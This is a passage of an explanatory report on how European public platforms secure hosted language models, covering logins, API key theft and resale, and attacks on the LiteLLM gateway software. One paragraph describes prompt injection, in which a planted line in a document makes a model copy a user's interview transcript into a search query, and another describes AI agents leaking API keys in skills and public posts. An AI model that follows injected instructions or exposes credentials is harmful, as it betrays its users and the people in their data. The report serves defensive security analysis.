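# Security of language model services on public EU AI platforms

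## Public European platforms that offer language models

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Most people use one through a commercial service such as ChatGPT. In Europe, supercomputing centres, universities and EU-funded projects now also run language models on shared computers for researchers, small companies and public bodies. The organisation that runs such a service is its *operator*. The operator provides *inference*, which means running a finished model to produce answers rather than training one.

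Users of these services submit unpublished results, interview transcripts, source code and internal memos, which the operator must keep from other users and from outsiders. Users may also do harm with the models, which can draft phishing emails as well as grant applications. Operators often call their services secure but publish little about how they protect users' material or prevent misuse.

### The AI-on-Demand platform

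The AI-on-Demand platform is an EU flagship project that gathers AI tools, data and services in one place. Its launch release of 24 June 2025 describes two tracks (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2025). Researchers get a catalogue of more than 500,000 datasets, tools and other resources. Businesses, start-ups and public sector organisations get a marketplace, low-code development tools, access to supercomputers, hosting and "Access to secure generative AI and large language model solutions". The release does not specify any models, hosts or security measures.

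Two projects built the platform with European Commission funding. AI4Europe was led from Cork, had 24 partners and €9 million, and handled the research side. DeployAI, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates, has 28 partners in 13 countries and €28 million, and started with the industry side. DeployAI took over the whole platform when AI4Europe ended in 2025, according to Aalto University's *DeployAI*. The project runs until December 2027.

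Specifics appear only in the legal pages, which are on the research side. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Privacy Policy* names the University of Bologna as *controller*, the body that in data protection law decides why and how personal data are used. It lists four security measures: strong passwords on all servers, encrypted web traffic, encrypted connections to the servers, and periodic updates. The wording allows for others, so the platform may well do more. The four listed are standard for any competently run website, and none is specific to language models. The only passage that concerns language models is about the site's own chatbot, which sends whatever a user types to Mistral AI, a French model developer, through that company's API (the interface by which one program calls another). The platform states that the input "is not stored", but does not make clear whether this covers Mistral's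 servers or only its own.

The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Terms of Use* cover users' duties in more detail. Users confirm that their activities comply with the EU's AI Act, and they may not upload malicious code or try to bypass safeguards. Anyone who finds a vulnerability should report it privately. The platform supplies everything "as is" and, as far as the law allows, accepts no liability for losses from unauthorised access to users' content. A small company would find little in either text about the platform's defences.

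The platform's other public material adds little. In its slides for industry, *One Platform. Two Gateways. AI For Europe*, the AI-on-Demand Platform briefly mentions language models as one of several developer tools and promises "secure, GDPR-compliant European infrastructure". CONVOTIS, the contractor that built the marketplace and the developer infrastructure, describes in *AI Platform for Europe* a private cloud operated entirely within Europe to "the highest standards". It names no controls, and a vendor's success story would be weak evidence even if it did. According to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Publication of Preprint Deliverables of Pre-PAI Project* (2023), an earlier preparatory project published preprints of its reports, including a roadmap and a report on trustworthy AI. It is not publicly clear whether DeployAI has written anything comparable on the security of its language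 model offer.

The one concrete lead is Aitta, an inference service that the Finnish national computing centre CSC runs on the LUMI supercomputer. CSC's *Run AI models with Aitta* states that the service is part of DeployAI and cites the data centre's ISO/IEC 27001 certification as its security credential. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security, so a data centre's certificate is little evidence of the security of the inference software running there. CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use* prohibit entering personal or sensitive data, and CSC's announcement of the service describes it as unsuited to production use. If the launch release was referring to Aitta when it used the word "secure", a firm hoping to build a product on the service would want to know about these restrictions early.

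### Three ways to supply a model

An operator can itself run *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Aitta is the plainest example. When a user with a CSC account and an active LUMI project sends a request, the service obtains computing capacity from the supercomputer's scheduling system, loads the model and forwards the request to the right node, according to CSC's *Aitta*. Users share the running copies of each model, which according to LUMI keeps costs low and means that popular models are often already loaded. The text stays on machines that a single organisation is responsible for, but CSC has to do all the securing itself.

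AI4EOSC, which builds AI tools for the European Open Science Cloud (the EU's effort to link up research data and services), also runs open-weight models, mostly from the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen families. In the design that Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI4EOSC*, each participating institution runs models with a program called vLLM and puts another program, LiteLLM, in front of them. A central copy of LiteLLM puts all the local ones behind a single address, so the partners can add a site without users having to change anything. According to AI4EOSC's user guide, people with full access who want more separation can have a model of their own. It runs on hardware reserved for them and co-workers they choose, but the GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do the computing) are less powerful than those in the shared service.

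FedLLM, based at EGI, connects language model services that separate organisations already operate. EGI is a federation of national computing infrastructures that serves over 160,000 researchers, and it provides FedLLM's login and common address. Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure*, report two initial providers, Masaryk University in Czechia and HUN-REN SZTAKI in Hungary. Together they offer six models of European, American and Chinese origin, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The service is open to early adopters. One of them, the neuroscience community Neurodesk, has already built it into its programming notebooks as a coding assistant and agent.

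EGI's *FedLLM* documentation states in a single sentence that the service processes user data only to deliver answers, and neither retains the data nor reuses them for training. EGI can ensure this on its own systems, but computers at Czech or Hungarian sites generate the answers. Masaryk's computing centre also runs a chat service under its own name, and CERIT-SC's *Chat AI* guide warns that this service stores conversations and uploaded files and has no certification for protected data. The warning doesn't contradict EGI's statement, because it concerns a different service and direct API access bypasses the chat's storage. It does show how much a federation's promise depends on each member applying the same rules.

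The remaining option is to relay requests to a commercial provider instead of running a model. The best-documented example is GPT@EC, which the European Commission launched as a pilot for its staff in October 2024 (European Commission, *Commission launches a new general-purpose AI tool*, 2024). It is included only for comparison because it is an internal tool. Some of its models run on Commission servers and others in the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon or at Mistral, so where a user's text goes depends on the model they choose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy authority, also uses GPT@EC. In its notice to staff, EDPS (2026) lists these companies as *processors*, bodies that handle personal data on a controller's behalf, and says that contracts bar the cloud providers from viewing prompts. The European Ombudsman's pilot used only a relayed model,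 OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud (European Ombudsman, *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*, 2025).

Relaying requests to an outside provider gives users proprietary models that no public centre could host. However, part of the protection is then a contract, and the operator cannot inspect the machine that runs the model. Researchers also encounter this arrangement outside Brussels. The Göttingen computing centre GWDG sends requests for certain models to Microsoft and withholds the user's identity. According to GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice*, however, the text itself is sent unfiltered, so Microsoft receives any name typed into the question. AI-on-Demand's chatbot also relays requests, in its case to Mistral.

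The EU's AI Factories, which are easily confused with these platforms, are hubs around the supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page lists 19 of them, plus 13 associated "antennas", offering computing power and support free of charge to small firms and start-ups. A factory mainly provides computing time, so the customer brings the software and has to secure much of it. Sipos and colleagues propose using the factories for large-scale training and fine-tuning, and EGI and its members for running models over the long term. The division is not strict, since Aitta is a service of the LUMI AI Factory.

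### The path of a request

Suppose a sociologist wants a summary of an interview transcript and turns to a platform put together roughly like AI4EOSC or FedLLM.

A researcher has to log in first. Research platforms commonly use *federated login*, in which she enters her password on her university's site and the university confirms her identity to the platform. EGI Check-in, the login service behind both AI-on-Demand and FedLLM, works this way, so neither platform sees the password. If she wants a script to send requests, she creates an *API key*, a secret string that lets a program use the service in her name. Keys leak easily because people paste them into code and then share the code. A thief who finds her key uses up her allowance, and his requests are recorded under her name. The operator loses computing time, and if the thief uses the model to write fraudulent emails, people with no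 connection to the platform may be harmed. AI4EOSC limits the damage with a daily budget that covers all of a user's keys together. For users in the group with the largest budget, though, that still allows about 15 million *tokens* of input to a large model. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that models process and operators use to measure usage.

Her request now reaches the *gateway*, the software that checks keys and quotas and forwards each request to a model. AI4EOSC and FedLLM both use LiteLLM as their gateway, so a single flaw in it can expose both platforms. The gateway handles every user's full *prompt*, which is everything sent to the model, including the transcript and any hidden instructions that the platform adds. An intruder who controls the gateway can therefore read or alter the traffic of every *tenant*, meaning every user or group whose data and work the operator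 must keep apart from those of others. The gateway also holds the credentials for the machines behind it, so such an attack harms the participating sites too.

At this point an operator can check the content, usually with a *guard model*, a separate classifier that looks for forbidden material in both the prompt and the answer. GPT@EC has such a scanner on the Commission's own premises, and it also covers the cloud models. EGI describes three components of FedLLM (web interface, gateway and inference backend), none of which is a content check. Sipos and colleagues list guardrails among the tools that trust in AI will require, but leave them to future projects. FedLLM may therefore have no such check, or EGI may not have described one. A guard model that lets through a request for malware harms people outside the platform, while one that blocks too readily shuts out toxicologists and scholars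 of hate speech, whose ordinary questions resemble abuse. The guard model also processes every transcript sent through it, so the sociologist's data could leak from there too.

The *serving engine* is the software that runs the model on GPUs and handles many requests at once. AI4EOSC uses vLLM, and EGI names vLLM as an example for FedLLM. To save work, an engine can keep a *prefix cache*, which stores the results of earlier computation and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. Tenants who share an engine are at risk because a bug could send one user's data to another, and an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening text. The machine's administrator can in principle also read prompts in memory, unless the operator uses a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area meant to hide data in use even from administrators.

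Heavy use and maintenance can disrupt users' work much as an attack would. CERIT-SC asks users not to set the model's context window larger than they need, because large settings take up GPU memory and slow responses for everyone. NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation* describes the language model service at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's computing centre as "heavily overrun from time to time". A maintenance shutdown there began on 31 August 2026 and was due to last until 4 September, but technical complications extended it to 8 September.

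The interface can paste a short document into the prompt whole. For a large collection, many platforms use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the documents into passages and adds those that seem relevant to the question to the prompt before the engine starts. The model's output can also call for a web search or a calculation, which other software carries out before returning the result to the model. Documents and tools both bring in text that the user did not write, which makes *prompt injection* possible: words in a document, web page or tool result make the model follow an outsider's instructions. A file from a stranger might contain a line that leads the model to put part of the conversation, such as a passage from the transcript, into a search query. This would harm the sociologist and the people she interviewed, who never agreed to use the platform. Data can also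 leave without an attack. CERIT-SC warns that external search tools may send information outside its infrastructure. Its chat also has a sandbox for running Python code. If code could break out of such a sandbox, it would endanger the operator and all the tenants.

According to AI4EOSC's *Privacy Policy*, the API logs record the address called, the time, the duration, the size of the request and any errors, but not the content. The chatbot keeps conversations and documents until the user deletes them. Storing full prompts creates an archive worth stealing, including interviewees' names. But an operator that keeps almost no logs will struggle to find out who used the service to write malware, or to tell users after a break-in whose data the intruder saw.

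### How this differs from a company's chatbot

A company that installs a chatbot for its staff faces most of these threats too, but it can discipline its users because it employs them. GPT@EC is similar, since the Supervisor can ask the Commission for information when it investigates its own employees. Most users of public platforms are strangers to the operator. AI-on-Demand accepts people who log in with a Google, LinkedIn or GitHub account, and may know little about them beyond an email address. Under AI4EOSC's *Acceptable Use Policy*, the platform can suspend an offender and report the matter to the home organisation or the police, though this would matter less to somebody using a stolen account than to a doctoral student.

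A company usually has one IT department, whereas in FedLLM, staff in Czechia, in Hungary and at EGI have to agree on how fast to install security fixes, how long to keep logs and who contacts whom after a break-in. Heredia and colleagues report that AI4EOSC has data processing agreements with all its infrastructure providers. EGI's public guide to FedLLM mentions no such agreements, so it is unclear whether FedLLM has them.

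Sipos and colleagues call sustainable funding the main challenge of EGI's strategy for 2026 to 2030, and want these activities to stop depending on individual projects. This matters for security because gateways and serving engines need constant patching, and a server may well stay online after the project that paid its engineers has ended. Spare capacity is limited even while the funding lasts. CERIT-SC, for example, tells its users that it has no backup of comparable scale for its hardware.

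Publicly funded platforms also have a duty to be open. AI4EOSC publishes all of its platform software and the recipes for deploying it, so other communities can reuse the work and anyone, including attackers, can examine the design. Openness also applies to what users may ask. A company can forbid its staff to ask a chatbot about nerve agents or extremist propaganda at no loss to itself, but a research platform with the same rule would turn away researchers who study these subjects.

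## Who gets access and how they are identified

Operators of public platforms have to admit people they have never met, and most leave it to universities to identify them through federated login. EGI Check-in, the login service for FedLLM, is a proxy between the universities and the platforms, but the platforms still decide what each user may do. According to EGI's *Check-in* (2022), a service that connects to Check-in once can accept users from every institution in eduGAIN, which links the national login federations of universities and research institutes.

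### From a university account to a model

To use FedLLM, the sociologist with the interview transcript picks her university from a list on Check-in's website and logs in on the university's own page, which may ask for her consent to release her data. The university then sends Check-in facts about her, known as attributes: an identifier, her name, her email address and, where a service needs it, her affiliation, such as staff or student.

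EGI's *Identity Providers* requires an identifier for each user that the university will never reassign. Otherwise, a new employee given a departed colleague's username might also get access to that colleague's account on the platform. If the university doesn't share a required attribute, the user enters it while registering with Check-in. Users get an EGI account once they accept the terms of use and confirm their email address.

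To use a model, she needs more than the account. She must also join a *virtual organisation* (VO), EGI's name for a group of users, usually a research community, who share resources. EGI gives vo.fedllm.egi.eu as an example of a VO that FedLLM supports, and the choice of models may depend on the VO. A VO manager often reviews applications. EGI advises managers not to accept members "arbitrarily", because membership can give access to data and computing resources, and expects managers to help its security teams. Managers can also divide a VO into groups with different permissions, for example one for people attending a workshop.

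From then on, each time she logs in, Check-in sends the service a single message with her EGI identifier, her VO memberships and roles, and a grade for how far the service can rely on her identity. The service uses this information to decide what she is allowed to do. The VO manager makes most of the human judgements in this process. EGI's guide to FedLLM does not describe how the managers of the FedLLM VO assess applicants, so an outsider cannot tell whether they examine each one or approve everyone with a university address.

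A legitimate user can also be unable to log in for administrative reasons. In the Netherlands, the national federation SURFconext requires a university's administrator to request the connection to Check-in, and until the administrator does so, staff who try to log in see an error message.

### What a login proves

A successful login shows that someone entered valid credentials for an account that is still open at the university. If the university also releases the account holder's affiliation, the platform learns their role according to the university's records. After an incident, the operator knows which institution to call. But a login is not evidence of good intentions, and someone using a professor's account can send the same harmful request as any other user.

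A logged-in session doesn't prove that the account's owner is at the keyboard. After a login, the browser stores a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in without re-entering the password on every page. (Session tokens are unrelated to the tokens in which models process text.) Malicious software on the user's computer can copy this token, and a thief who reuses it needs neither the password nor a second factor, such as a code from a phone. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, from the login company Okta, examined one batch of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that still worked. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft, but the attack works as described whether or not its figures are accurate.

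Even the affiliation can be out of date. EGI lets users link several identities to one account, such as a university login, a Google account and ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers. Users whose university account has expired can still log in with another linked identity, which EGI presents as an advantage. This helps researchers who are between jobs, but it also means that former employees may keep their access unless the service checks which identity they used for that login.

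In *The EGI AAI CheckIn Service*, Koumantaros presented an early proposal for assurance levels in Check-in. It put social media accounts at level 0 because nobody vets their holders and nothing guarantees that the identifier is unique. Level 1 covered credentials good enough for use across a federation, though some applications might require more. EGI now warns users that services may restrict their access if they log in with an identity below the required level, even when a stronger one is linked to the same account.

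The grade depends partly on the user's institution. To give its users a higher level and access to more EGI services, a university has to meet Sirtfi, a set of requirements on operational security, incident response and the ability to trace what an account did. The university must be able to help when one of its accounts is involved in an attack, but meeting Sirtfi doesn't make the account holder more trustworthy.

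People without an institution can open an EGI account with Google or ORCID. Their access then depends on the service and on whether a virtual organisation (VO) accepts them. EGI treats each unlinked login as a different person, so one person could get several accounts, each with its own quota, if a service accepted weak identities and its VO managers did not notice.

### Access by role: the EOSC EU Node

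The EOSC EU Node is the European Commission's entry point to the European Open Science Cloud, with virtual machines, notebooks and storage for researchers. The Commission's *EOSC EU Node User Access Policy* lists no language model service, but it explains how a platform can use people's attributes to decide their access rights. Users exchange credits for services. The credits have no monetary value, and the Node tops them up every 90 days.

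| Group | Who belongs to it | What they can use | Credits per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-0, Explorer | Anyone not logged in | Public pages and open resources | None |
| AP-A, Observer | Anyone with an eduGAIN or EU Login account | Services in view-only mode | 0 |
| AP-A1, Collaborator | Employees of institutions in the EU and associated countries; staff of the Commission and its agencies | Small virtual machines, small and medium notebooks | 1,000 |
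| AP-B, Investigator | Academic faculty in the same countries; staff of the Commission's Joint Research Centre | All sizes, including machines with a GPU | 2,000, plus 6,000 per group |

The largest virtual machine, which has one GPU, uses 400 credits a day, so an Investigator's personal allowance covers five days. A project with EU funding can apply for a grant of up to 40,000 credits, enough for 100 days.

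Under these rules, access depends more on a person's role than on proof of identity. EU Login accepts national electronic identity cards through a scheme called eIDAS, and these cards are stronger proof of identity than most university accounts. But a citizen scientist who logs in with one remains an Observer and cannot run anything. Students are also Observers, as are alumni and library visitors with a university login. Social media accounts do not qualify even for view-only access.

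The policy lets some users gain more access than their category normally allows. Doctoral candidates and others in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship programme can ask the helpdesk for Investigator status and show a contract or grant agreement. An Investigator may invite any number of logged-in users, including Observers, to a group. Those users inherit the group's rights, except that they cannot start new services. A Collaborator can also promote herself after using at least 70% of her credits in two consecutive periods, provided the Node has not reclaimed idle resources from her. This rewards good use of the machines but involves no further review of what she is doing. The Commission reserves the right to audit logs and suspend users afterwards.

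### Access by project: the AI Factories

Small firms rarely have an eduGAIN login. Their applications to the AI Factories for computing time concern a project rather than a person's role. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, a small firm or start-up sends a short application explaining the relevance of its proposal. EuroHPC JU checks eligibility and technical fit, and can grant access within two working days, without a competition, for one to three months. *Get access*, a page from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4I, lists up to 5,000 GPU hours for beginners (about seven GPUs running for a month) with the same two-day wait.

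Firms with more experience can request up to 50,000 GPU hours through EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, with approval within four working days. Larger requests go through Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year. These proposals need a technical evaluation and peer review, and applicants get an answer within ten working days of the cut-off date, which falls twice a month, according to the call text reproduced on the grants website Granted AI.

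Universities and public bodies cannot use any of these three modes. According to EuroHPC JU, they apply through a separate call for science and collaborative EU projects, in which experts review every proposal and successful applicants get resources up to a month after the cut-off date. A start-up with a modest request may well get access weeks earlier than a university researcher.

Requests for more computing time get more scrutiny because the purpose of the review is to share out scarce machines, so the level of scrutiny is a poor guide to the risk of abuse. Someone who wants a model to write fraudulent emails needs very few GPU hours, and the steps that EuroHPC JU lists for Playground access include no check for misuse. These procedures would also be impractical for a language model service, since a user who has to wait two days to try a question will probably go to ChatGPT. It is harder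 to decide whether closer vetting should give users access to stronger or less filtered models than whether it should give them more hours.

### How API keys weaken the login

All these checks happen before or during login, and an API key skips the login. In FedLLM, the sociologist creates a key in her account settings, and her script then sends it with each request. The gateway can verify that the key is valid but not who is using it. Her university does not confirm that she still works there, and she does not need a second factor. If she changes jobs or her VO manager removes her, the key stops working only if the operator has tied keys to membership. EGI's guide does not specify how long keys last or what happens to them when a membership ends.

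GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, found 23.8 million passwords, keys and similar secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites this count but cautions that it is a vendor's measurement, and that finding a secret doesn't establish that it worked or that anyone exploited it. The paper also cites research in which many published secrets remained valid long afterwards, which matters more here than the total. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an average of 46,000 OpenAI keys a month were already leaking a few years ago.

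AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, have created new ways for keys to leak. Many agents load "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular job. A skill can contain a key in an ordinary English sentence, or print one to the screen, which adds it to the text the model reads. Scanners that look for keys in program code miss both kinds of leak, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Agents also publish keys themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The scan only matched patterns, so some of the strings may have been dummy keys.

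Users also share keys on purpose, as when a doctoral student lends hers to a colleague whose application is still pending, or a research group puts one key into a shared script. The operator's logs then show several people's work under one person's identity, and nobody in the group is sure who else has the key. Attackers can also steal keys in bulk by compromising the software that handles them.

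### The trade in stolen access

Criminals have built a business on such leaks, known as *LLMjacking*. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which some participants searched the internet for exposed model services, others tested whether the access worked, and others resold it at a discount. The security company Sysdig adds that the sellers traded over Telegram and the chat service Discord. The campaign's targets included services with weak login protection or none at all. This matters to operators that run their own models, because a serving engine that anyone can reach directly from the internet is open to abuse even if nobody has leaked a key.

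In January 2025, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over the use of customers' stolen keys. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, reports that victims received fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*), and a few lost $1 million before they cut off the thieves (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). David also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited AI use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

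*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand for unofficial access partly to researchers and students who cannot afford the leading commercial models or live in countries where the providers do not sell them. The providers' terms forbid reselling keys, but the discounts still attract customers. Someone with a legitimate free key from a public platform could sell it in the same market.

It is less clear how much this theft affects European public platforms. The victims Sugue lists were finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region. The thieves mostly targeted expensive proprietary models. Open-weight models are less tempting because anyone can download them, although few people own the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3, which FedLLM offers for free.

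Public platforms do have one disadvantage compared with those companies, which will eventually see the invoice even if they miss every other sign. A free service has no invoice, so the first symptom may be slow answers for everyone, which users could easily attribute to a busy week.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Operators cannot stop users from leaking keys, but they can limit the damage, most simply by making keys expire. If a key lasts 30 days, a thief who finds it in two-year-old code cannot use it. Expiry inconveniences researchers whose long-running scripts stop when they forget to renew their keys, which is probably why many services issue keys without an end date.

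A key should also give access to as little as possible. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports a case that researchers at the security company Fortinet investigated. The attackers had a long-lived key to a customer's account at Amazon's cloud and used it to run paid models at the customer's expense. The key carried full administrator rights, far more than querying a model requires. On a research platform, a key for one project could work with only one model, or only from the university's network. The sociologist's script could still use such a key, but the key would be hard to resell.

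Quotas limit the loss even when nobody notices the theft. Suppose a thief steals a key with a cap of 2 million tokens a day, and the operator finds out after five days. The thief can use at most 10 million tokens in that time. If the key had no cap and the thief used 1,000 tokens a second, he would use 86.4 million tokens a day, or 432 million over the five days. With the cap, he would reach the daily limit after about 33 minutes at that speed. The platform would then refuse the sociologist's own requests, which might lead her to report the problem on the first day.

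The size of the cap matters. AI4EOSC's largest daily budget, about 15 million input tokens, would allow 75 million in five days. FedLLM's guide states only that quotas and rate limits may apply. A cap protects computing time much better than it protects the public, because if a fraudulent email takes 500 tokens, even 10 million tokens are enough for 20,000 emails.

Fast detection can therefore limit losses more than the cap does. An operator that blocks the uncapped key after one hour loses 3.6 million tokens, less than it would lose through the capped key over five days. To react that quickly, it needs automatic alerts on unusual use, such as sudden activity at night or from another country. Auth0, a login service owned by Okta, warns that traffic from stolen keys often resembles legitimate use, and recommends first recording what normal use looks like. Normal use is hard to define for researchers.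 A historian who asks three questions a week may one evening send 40,000 scanned letters through the model, and a new user has no earlier activity to compare against. Messaging the key's owner would often be a better first response than blocking the key.

When the operator learns that a key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key immediately at every site that accepts it. Blocking the user's login is not enough if her keys still work. The operator may also need to replace many keys at once. On 1 June 2024 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to users' stored secrets, and advised affected users to change their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites this incident to argue that platforms holding many credentials need replacement, revocation, narrow permissions and audit from the start. For agents,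 the paper evaluates a stricter arrangement in which a separate vault holds the key and the model never reads it.

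## The gateway software and its supply chain

The model servers accept requests from the gateway rather than from individual users, so the gateway forwards each prompt with its own credentials and needs working ones for every server or outside provider. An attacker who steals these credentials can reach everything behind the gateway, whereas a stolen user key gives access to only one account. Every prompt and answer also passes through the gateway, so an attacker would gain more by compromising it than any other part of the service.

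AI4EOSC and FedLLM both use LiteLLM, open-source software that gives access to more than 100 model providers through a single interface. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it sees.

In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM's official releases. Between the two attacks, security companies disclosed several serious flaws in LiteLLM's own code.

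### The poisoned releases of March

A *supply chain attack* reaches its victims through software they trust. The attack in March began with Trivy, a free tool from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy's developers keep their code on GitHub, which can run scripts automatically when somebody proposes a change. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) report in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that an attacker abused one of these scripts. A criminal group known as TeamPCP then distributed a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

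LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their *pipeline*, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes each new version. The pipeline automatically installed the malicious version of Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). This exposed the token LiteLLM used to publish its software on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

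The code collected keys for logging in to other servers, cloud credentials, database passwords, private encryption keys, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. It also tried to spread across Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, and to install a back door. In version 1.82.7 it ran when a program loaded certain parts of LiteLLM, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine (Infosecurity Magazine, *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, 2026).

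LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and is the better source because PyPI's staff handled the removal. It lists more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims was probably much smaller, since automated systems often download the same package many times a day. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people noticed the attack only because a bug made the malicious code start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine.

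In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations. SC Media reports that CloudSEK describes this figure as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months after the attack, even though the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

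### The breach at the European Commission

Attackers had already used Trivy against the European Commission, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The Commission had received a malicious version through normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain an API key for Amazon's cloud, where the Commission hosts public websites under europa.eu. The key gave them management rights over other Commission accounts there.

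That same day, they searched for more secrets with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool that finds credentials and tests whether they work. They also created a new key and attached it to an existing user, which made their activity harder to spot. An extra key can let a thief keep access after the victim blocks the first one. Then they explored the system.

The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft. They pointed to misuse of Amazon's interfaces and an abnormal rise in network traffic. The next day, the Commission informed CERT-EU and disabled the stolen key and the new keys.

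The attackers had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB unpacked. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published all of it on the dark web. It is unclear whether TeamPCP handed its access to ShinyHunters or whether ShinyHunters handled only the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

The data included names, usernames, email addresses and 51,992 files relating to outgoing emails. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some were replies to messages from the public and may quote what people had written. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. No website went offline. CERT-EU had found no sign that the attackers moved into other Commission accounts, although they might have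 been able to do so with the key.

The breach hit web hosting, not a language model service, and CERT-EU's account does not mention GPT@EC. It matters to public AI platforms because a single key exposed data belonging to other EU bodies. Those bodies could have run their own systems perfectly and still lost data, because they depended on the Commission's choice of scanner and how the Commission's key was set up. Meetings with the affected clients began on 31 March, three days after the data appeared online, though the Commission had also sent notices to data protection officers. A platform that serves dozens of universities through one gateway concentrates risk in the same way, and probably has fewer people monitoring its network than the Commission does.

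### Flaws in LiteLLM's own code

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. The first version released through it was 1.83.0, on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Such a pipeline protects users from code inserted by outsiders, but not from mistakes in the code the developers write themselves.

Wiz's researchers used the AI programming tool Claude Code to look for such mistakes and published the results on 9 September. The first flaw was in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It had to accept both LiteLLM's own keys and login tokens from services such as GitHub, which LiteLLM could not verify itself. When a token failed the check, the program treated it as one of these outside tokens and let the request through,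 so any invented token opened a session. What an intruder could do then depended on which tools the operator had connected and made available to everyone. With a database tool, for example, an intruder could run queries.

The second flaw was in LiteLLM's guardrails, which can check prompts and answers. Administrators can write their own guardrails in Python, and an attacker with administrator access could use this feature to run any code on the gateway's server with full control of the machine.

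Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM installations on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login, both of which gave visitors administrator access. Shriki does not break this figure down by type of owner, and some of the installations may have been abandoned tests that gave access to nothing valuable. Attackers did exploit the MCP flaw on decoy servers that Wiz had set up, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

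LiteLLM has fixed both flaws. It has not changed a feature that lets the gateway forward requests to any address without checking it. Someone with sufficient access can use this feature to steal the credentials that a cloud provider issues to the server. Wiz reported the technique but does not class it as a vulnerability.

On 13 October the security company Check Point published two more flaws. One was a missing permission check that let any user change the gateway's settings and, from there, run malicious code. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the keys for model providers. A Check Point researcher told Palmer (2026) that anyone with an account could take over a vulnerable gateway (*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*).

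That condition is much easier to meet on a public platform, with account holders at many institutions, than in a company. A single stolen university password might be enough. However, version 1.83.9 already contained the fixes, and LiteLLM had reached version 1.106.2 by the time of the next attack, so the two flaws mainly threatened operators who were far behind on updates. Heredia et al. and Sipos et al. describe how their platforms use LiteLLM but do not give a version number.

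### The poisoned release of 21 October

The second supply chain attack began on 27 May, when LiteLLM staff mistakenly uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

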